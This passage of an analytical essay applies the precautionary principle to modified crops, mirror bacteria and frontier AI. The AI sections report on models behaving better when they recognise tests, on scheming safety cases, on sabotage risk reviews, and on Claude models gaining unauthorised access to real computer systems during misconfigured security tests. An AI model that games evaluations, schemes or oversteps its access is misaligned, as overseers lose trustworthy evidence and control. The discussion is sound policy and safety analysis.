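Whether these conditions are met depends on the crop and the place. A wealthy country loses little by refusing a soya bean that saves its farmers some weeding. But a larger maize harvest matters a great deal to a farmer who may go hungry after a drought, so Gardiner's principle doesn't require her government to ban the modified maize. The principle may not apply in the wealthy country either, unless someone can describe a realistic way for the crop to cause a catastrophe.

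Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) answers Sunstein's objection more directly. Steel requires precautions to be proportionate, which has two parts. First, a precaution must be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle that supports it must not also count against it. Second, if several precautions are consistent, a government should prefer the less costly ones.

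Suppose a government bans any crop that could plausibly cause many deaths. If the ban itself could plausibly cause many deaths from hunger, the same standard would rule it out. The government could then demand stronger evidence of harm before it acts, or choose a milder precaution such as field trials and monitoring. Taleb and his co-authors could pass this consistency test by counting only irreversible, worldwide harm, since humanity as a whole recovers from famines. They would still have to show that such harm is plausible. Steel's preference for cheaper measures would then favour sterile plants or isolated fields over a ban, if they worked equally well.

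### Precaution in European law

The European Union's treaties have required environmental policy to follow the precautionary principle since 1993 but do not define it. In 2000 the European Commission said that measures taken under the principle should be proportionate to the intended level of protection and consistent with those in similar cases. It also said that officials should examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and revise the measures when the science changes.

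The EU applies precaution to modified crops through a licensing system. Under a 2001 directive, a company must get authorisation before releasing a modified organism. It must assess the risks to health and the environment, and keep monitoring the crop after approval. Approval lasts at most ten years. The burden of proof is on the company, as in strong versions of the precautionary principle, but regulators do not demand near-certainty that the crop is safe.

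EU courts have also limited what governments can do as a precaution. In 2002, in a case that Pfizer brought over an antibiotic in animal feed, judges ruled that authorities may act before scientists have proved a risk but may not act on a purely hypothetical one. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that Italy could not use the precautionary principle alone to ban a modified maize that the EU had already assessed and authorised. An emergency ban required evidence that the maize was likely to pose a serious risk.

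Since 2015, national governments in the EU have been able to stop farmers from growing a modified crop without showing that it poses any risk, and more than half have done so. European farmers grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Yet the EU imports large amounts of modified soya for animal feed.

Newer gene-editing methods change a plant's DNA at chosen points, often without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that the 2001 directive covers gene-edited plants. The directive exempts plants that breeders produce by using radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, because such plants have a long safety record.

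That will change under Regulation 2026/1388, which the European Parliament adopted on 17 June 2026. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes its two categories. Category 1 plants count as equivalent to conventional ones and follow a simplified procedure, while category 2 plants stay under an adapted version of the existing rules. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes that could have come from conventional breeding, according to *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, Europe Sun's reprint of Parliament's press release.

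The number of changes is only a rough guide to danger, since one change can be more dangerous than many. Parliament seems to have recognised this, because it insisted on excluding herbicide-tolerant and insecticide-producing plants from category 1. The National Academies also found clearer evidence for resistant weeds than for any other problem.

Opponents think the new rules go too far. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) carried a statement that lawmakers had abolished minimum rights for consumers, breeders and food companies. Regnault-Roger and colleagues think the rules should go further in some respects, since the EU still has no comparable procedure for gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms. The regulation applies two years after it enters into force, so the old rules will continue to cover gene-edited plants until at least the summer of 2028.

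### The case against mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. It could not evolve from existing life, so it would exist only if someone made it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists urged that nobody create mirror bacteria. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), they write that most of them had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose major risks, and some had even had a long-term goal of creating them. Their warning is more credible than one from people who had always opposed the research, because some of them were arguing against their own plans.

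Adamala and colleagues reason that immune systems, which identify microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, might fail to respond to the reversed molecules of mirror bacteria. Viruses and other natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack mirror bacteria. The researchers could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and cause deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They call their analysis uncertain, but unlike the ruin argument about crops, it describes how the organism would spread and why it would do harm.

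They also considered safeguards. Scientists might design mirror bacteria that can live only in a laboratory, but evolution or human error could defeat the design, and high-containment laboratories have accidents too. If 100 laboratories kept mirror bacteria for 20 years, and each had a 99.9% chance of avoiding an escape in any given year, the chance of at least one escape would be 86%.

Preventing accidents would not be enough, because someone might remove the safeguards on purpose. For this reason, two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that mirror bacteria could perhaps be safe from accidents but not secure against misuse. Medicines and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but Adamala and colleagues doubt that these measures could stop the bacteria from spreading through wild ecosystems.

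The benefits of mirror bacteria look small. Researchers value mirror molecules as possible drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Mirror bacteria might help manufacture these molecules, but chemists can make them in other ways.

The case against creating mirror bacteria doesn't depend on the harm being infinite. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that creating them would kill a tenth of humanity. With 8 billion people, that is 80,000 expected deaths. If there is also a 90% chance that the warning is mistaken and the organisms would be harmless, the figure is still 8,000. These numbers are invented, but the benefits would have to be very large to outweigh expected losses of this size, and most of them seem to be available without the risk.

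The different versions of precaution also lead to the same conclusion about mirror bacteria, which they did not for maize. Gardiner's conditions hold because nobody has reliable probabilities, nobody gives up much by doing without mirror bacteria, and the worst case is unacceptable and has a plausible mechanism. A ban creates no comparable danger of its own, which satisfies Steel's consistency requirement and removes Sunstein's main objection. If the ban proved mistaken, it would mostly have delayed some research, a smaller loss than the harvests lost every year under a mistaken ban on useful crops.

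### Policy on mirror life in 2025 and 2026

The warning seems to have changed what scientists do. The two scientists writing in Think Global Health knew of no remaining research that aimed to create mirror bacteria. After a February 2025 meeting at Asilomar, California, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in stating that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.

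The US government has reversed its position on funding mirror-life research. In 2019 the National Science Foundation awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million for work towards synthetic mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* banned federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, and a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in this category. Researchers who fail to report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

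The policy does not make it illegal to create mirror bacteria with private money. Its drafters acknowledge that stopping all such research would take new legislation. By September 2026 no government had passed a law against mirror life, and scientists disagreed about a ban, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

A law would have to define where acceptable research ends. Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions on work with individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, but they want to prevent anyone from making a complete set of the main components of a mirror cell. Regulators would have to decide whether research between those two points is useful chemistry or mostly a step towards an organism.

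Policymakers probably have some time. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, written for the RAND Corporation, Glickstein and colleagues (2026) estimate that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. But a ban may become more expensive the longer policymakers wait, because more companies will have invested in mirror molecules and the ban may cover more of their work.

The scientists' proposal also allows for the possibility that they are wrong. Researchers can study how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules without making anything that reproduces. Finding that immune systems recognise these molecules well would weaken a main part of the warning, and governments could then reconsider the ban before anyone had made mirror bacteria.

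## Frontier AI: acting when danger cannot be ruled out

A ban on mirror bacteria disrupts little because nobody has made any. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, are already in wide use, and developers release new ones every few months. One fear is that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Another is that it could act against its developers' intentions and people would be unable to stop it. Neither danger has led to a catastrophe so far, so developers have to choose precautions without being able to demonstrate these dangers or rule them out.

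### Why the safety record is so thin

The rule of three assumes unchanged conditions, but a new model may have abilities that the last one lacked. Evidence from the millions of requests a popular model answers each day may therefore not apply to its successor. Tests before release cover only a small part of what people will do with the new model. If 3,000 test requests produce no dangerous answer, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% per request. At 100 million requests a day, that bound would allow 100,000 dangerous answers daily.

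A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it does, more tests of the same kind add little evidence of safety. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, thought this might have weakened the developer Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed and suspected there was more. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether companies have simply trained their models to do well on the companies' own tests.

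Even measuring what a model can do has become difficult. In June 2026, METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but the tasks were not hard enough to show one. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on its poor choices in a more open-ended task and partly on the trend from earlier models.

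Smaller failures have happened, but they are hard to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had set up the connection wrongly. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It later found the fourth among transcripts with internet access that the search had missed. The company then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four cases and no others as serious.

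Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts came from work in which such an incident was much less likely. Neither rate applies to ordinary use. The four cases were also not independent, because one outside partner built all the tests involved.

The larger search is still useful because it found the four known cases again, which was a small check on the search itself. If a search finds each case with probability r, it finds all four with probability r⁴, which is 5% when r is 0.47. So, with 95% confidence, Anthropic's search finds at least 47% of such cases, and it could have missed several.

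### Forecasting rare behaviour from a sample

Researchers have tried to estimate how a model will behave over far more requests than they can test. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same request safely thousands of times and harmfully the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere therefore estimated the probability of a particular harmful response to each request in a sample. This probability can be far too small for the response to show up in an ordinary test.

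Most requests have a negligible probability of producing the harmful response, but a few have a much higher one. As people send more requests, the highest probability among them is likely to rise. Jones and colleagues found that it rises in a regular way. They converted each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and found that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score increases. They extended this line much as banks extend a curve fitted to their largest losses.

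If the worst request has a 1 in 10^k chance of producing a harmful response, each tenfold increase in the number of requests divides k by the same factor. For example, if the worst of 100 test requests has a 1 in 10^6 chance and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance, the factor is 6/4, or 1.5.

| Number of requests | Chance of a harmful response to the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
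| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

A model that is 99.99% safe on the worst request in the test would be only about 93% safe on the worst of a million requests.

The method worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as the researchers had tested. Anthropic reported that 86% of the forecasts in one set came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem will probably appear after release, but not to support a precise claim about safety.

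The forecasts also assume that future requests, though more numerous, will be roughly like those in the sample. But a new group of users may ask for something quite different, and a few people will deliberately search for the worst request. Someone also has to specify a harmful behaviour before anyone can estimate its probability.

In December 2025, researchers at OpenAI described a way to make the sample more realistic. They took real conversations with earlier models, removed users' identities and had a new model write the next reply. Such conversations are harder for a model to recognise as tests. But they were held with a weaker model, and people may trust a stronger one with tasks that nobody gave its predecessor.

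### "Cannot rule out" as a trigger

Several developers have rules that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability. In 2025, for example, one threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not established that the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold. ASL-3 is the company's name for both a level of risk and the safeguards that go with it. Anthropic explained that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible for Claude Opus 4", although it had been possible for every earlier model. It called the step "precautionary and provisional".

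One reason was a small trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, and those who had only the internet scored 25%, each plus or minus 13 points. The model clearly helped people write the plan, but a written exercise cannot show whether it would have helped anyone produce a working weapon.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The company's threshold for high capability was that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety documentation that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but treated it as having reached the threshold anyway and described this as "a precautionary approach".

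These decisions put the burden of proof on the developer. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, an inconclusive trial leads to safeguards, which it would not do if someone had to show a danger first. As in strong versions of the precautionary principle, doubt counts against the product, but here it leads to safeguards rather than a ban, so the company may still release the model. The company also decides for itself whether it has ruled the danger out.

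This kind of trigger becomes less informative as models improve. Once every new model passes the available tests, nobody can rule out the danger for any of them, and the trigger no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones. Safety then depends on whether the safeguards are good enough.

Even experts with unusual access can disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because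 Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers.

Companies can also change the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Some flexibility is reasonable in rules written for models not yet built. But a promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, which is also when a company has most reason to use its flexibility.

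### What a false alarm costs

If the alarm is false, the company pays for safeguards it didn't need and some users have harmless requests refused. One of Anthropic's main safeguards against dangerous weapons is a set of classifiers, separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. An early version, described in January 2025, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computing cost of running the model by 24%. A version from January 2026 refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic and added only about 1% to the computing cost. For every 100 million harmless requests, extra refusals fell from 380,000 to about 50,000.

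These averages don't show who is affected. A novelist may never get a refusal, while a vaccine researcher could get them often because her ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones.

Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on its cost, the probability of danger and how much harm it would prevent. Suppose safeguards cost $100 million a year. If the model has the dangerous ability, the expected harm without safeguards is $50 billion a year, and the safeguards would prevent half of it. They are worth their cost if the chance that the model has the ability is above 0.4%. Suppose instead that the company withholds the model, which prevents all the harm but costs $10 billion a year. The chance would have to be above 20% for this to be worthwhile.

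The figures are invented, but they show why "we cannot rule it out" can be a good reason for a filter and a poor one for a ban. The phrase covers both a 1% chance and a 40% chance, so a developer that uses it should give at least a rough probability range, especially before deciding on an expensive measure.

### A safety case without a confidence level

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They argued that to cause severe harm this way, a model would have to be as good as the best humans at acting unnoticed and understand its own situation well enough to exploit it. From the model's results on test tasks, they concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both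 abilities.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining this argument and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Robin Bloomfield had helped to work out how doubt limits a claim about software reliability. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and its tests, but found no analysis of how critical the claims were or how much confidence they needed. DeepMind had listed some weaknesses in its argument without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable.

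A developer cannot judge whether it has enough evidence until it specifies how much confidence it needs. Suppose it starts by assuming an even chance that a model lacks a dangerous ability. By Bayes' rule, a test result that is twice as likely when the ability is absent as when it is present raises the developer's confidence to 67%. A result ten times as likely raises it to 91%, and reaching 99.9% takes a result about 1,000 times as likely. Such strong evidence is very hard to obtain if the model can hide the ability during tests.

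Barrett and colleagues used verbal ratings instead of numbers of this kind because the evidence overlapped and the probabilities would have been highly subjective. They rated the tests as "moderate confirmation" that Gemini did poorly at the particular stealth tasks DeepMind had designed, but only "weak confirmation" that it would lack the relevant ability in real use. They rated the tests of whether the model understood its situation the same way.

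The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm at a company. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had hidden anything. This case alone supports the reviewers' point, because someone who wanted to cause an outage could have released the same update on purpose. Another of their examples is weaker, because it falls short of the $1 billion they used as a minimum for severe harm. In that case, a 2012 software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes, less than half the minimum.

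The reviewers may have judged the safety case too strictly. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on a release or had written it as research, and they applied the standard for a release. But some of the gaps would matter in either case. DeepMind did not define severe harm, or specify which tools the model would have and which of Google's about 185,000 employees would use it.

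The safety case could also go out of date quickly. It relied on Gemini lacking certain abilities, but some of these are useful in a product, so DeepMind was working to improve them. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to say what observed behaviour would invalidate the argument.

### Accepting the conclusion but not the reasons

Anthropic has published assessments of the risk that its models will act against its intentions and contribute to a catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from the models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low", but thought the evidence could still support "very low".

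Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new rating with a chain of claims that state likelihood in words instead of numbers. One claim is that severe misalignment (a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend) that is unnoticed and affects the model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four further claims support this one. Experience with earlier models and Anthropic's own tests each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of the models' actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely".

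The combined strength of these four kinds of evidence depends heavily on whether they can fail together. Suppose that "unlikely" means a 10% chance of missing the problem and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%. If the chances are independent, all four miss the problem about one time in 1,100. But if there is also a 2% chance of a single flaw that defeats all four, the total is about 2%, more than 20 times higher. Evaluation awareness could be such a flaw, at least in part, because it could make both earlier and current models look better than they are. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

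In October 2026 METR published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The best guess of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

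A reviewer can accept that a model is safe and still reject the argument offered for its safety. Similarly, an inspector may agree that a bridge is safe because only bicycles use it, but reject the engineer's calculation of how much weight it can hold. The reason the bridge is safe matters when the traffic changes. If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, the conclusion will stop holding as their abilities grow, perhaps with the next release. If good training or reliable monitoring had made them safe, more of the conclusion might apply to later models.

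METR had reached a similar position in its March review of Claude Opus 4.6. It accepted that the risk was very low but found several supporting claims weak. It was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks were useful evidence that the model had no dramatic hidden abilities, but much weaker evidence that it would not misbehave in rare circumstances. This kind of evidence is also available only after the release that the assessment is supposed to inform.

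The October review had limits too. Jurkovic and colleagues called it relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

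### Ten per cent and other estimates

By September 2026, some people working on AI publicly put the chance that it would cause human extinction at 10% or more. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) notes that in some circles even 30% within five years is not an extreme view. He had long worried more about climate change than about AI, and he says his earlier arguments against the danger from AI were the kind that come to mind first and have well-known answers. He says he is far too uncertain to defend any particular probability.

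Gowers joined the advisory panel of an institute founded by Jacob Tsimerman, a fellow mathematician who turned to AI safety after winning a Fields Medal in 2026. Gowers argues that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That figure is correct if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. If it means a thousandth of the existing risk, and that risk is 10%, the expected number is about 800,000.

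An advantage of his argument is that it doesn't require knowing whether the total risk is 10% or 30%. But it does depend on the size of the reduction in risk, and there is no more evidence about that than about the total. Weitzman's argument about climate change had the same gap.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from theory. For extinction by AI, there are no similar past cases and no accepted theory, so estimates rest on personal judgement. A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is little evidence of skill at judging rare events.

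Experience also corrects such estimates slowly because, as with the LHC, survival is weak evidence. A year without a catastrophe favours a 0.1% estimate of that year's risk over a 10% estimate by only 1.11 to 1.

Surveys support part of this criticism. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%. Other researchers were asked for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%. This narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so either the wording influenced the answers or the two groups happened to differ.

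Experts also disagree about the risk. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among specialists and 0.38% among people with outstanding forecasting records, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap.

These results are good reasons to distrust any single estimate, but they don't show that the risk is small. A government that does nothing is also relying on a guess. Even a 0.38% risk would mean 30 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones. Their advice works well for cheap measures, such as protecting a model from theft, but gives less guidance on a long pause in AI development, which might be sensible if the risk is 10% and wasteful if it is 0.01%.

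### Numerical limits on risk

Some researchers want society to set a maximum acceptable risk in advance. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has suggested that the chance of extinction from AI should be below 1 in 100 million per year. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on companies to calculate the probability of losing control of highly advanced AI before building it, as Arthur Compton supposedly did for the first nuclear test. That precedent is weak because Compton apparently made up his number.

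A risk limit set in advance would require companies to explain their reasoning and let outsiders object before a release instead of afterwards. It would also prevent a company from deciding what risk was acceptable after seeing its own results.

But nobody can currently show that a model meets a limit as strict as Russell's. Suppose a developer's safety argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. By the formula for argument failure, the yearly chance of extinction if the argument is flawed must then be below 1 in 100,000. The tests described above cannot establish this. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the DeepMind review, stresses that moving from everyday reliability to that of aviation takes a "massive increase in rigour and evidence".

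Critics therefore fear false precision. If a company can release a product only when its estimated risk is below the limit, its analysts will be under pressure to produce an estimate below it. NASA's managers showed how easily an organisation can come to believe a number because it needs that number to be true. Regulators could reject any estimate they consider poorly supported, but with a limit of 1 in 100 million they might have to reject every model, which would amount to a ban.

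Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Society would decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies would use that limit mainly to set thresholds for abilities they can test, such as how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory task. Someone would still have to judge how much risk a given ability creates, but could do it once, before a particular release is at stake. Risk estimates would inform decisions about individual models but would not be the only basis for them.

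### A legal duty of precaution

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They reason that precaution is a general principle of international law and that the human right to life requires states to protect people from serious threats. Scientists disagree about the probability of extinction, but most accept that it is not zero, and the harm would be irreversible, so on this argument uncertainty does not excuse states from acting.

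Whether international law requires all states to take precautions is disputed. A trade panel declined to settle the question in 2006, but in 2011 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea noted a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. Arguing only that a risk is not zero is also weak, because almost nothing is entirely free of risk. European judges rejected precaution against purely hypothetical dangers for this reason. A court would need a plausible account of how AI could cause extinction, which Druzin and colleagues try to provide.

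They overstate one piece of evidence by conflating two surveys. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and write that these respondents put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10% or higher. But the researchers in that survey only agreed or disagreed that a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war was plausible. The probabilities come from the AI Impacts survey, in which 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance and a quarter gave it no chance.

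A duty to act would not settle how strict the rules should be, and delay also does harm. If advanced AI would save 100,000 lives a year through better medicine, postponing it by a year would lead to 100,000 more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 80,000. That is a small reduction compared with the estimates above, and the reduction needed is smaller still if we also count future generations. But a delay reduces the risk only if developers use the time to make their models safer, and if only the most careful ones wait, others may overtake them.

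In September 2026 Cotra noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to improve safety after a series of incidents. An agreement between states could extend similar restraint to developers who would not choose it themselves. Inspectors would need something definite to check, but Cotra points out that companies do not yet make risk claims that anyone can cleanly verify.
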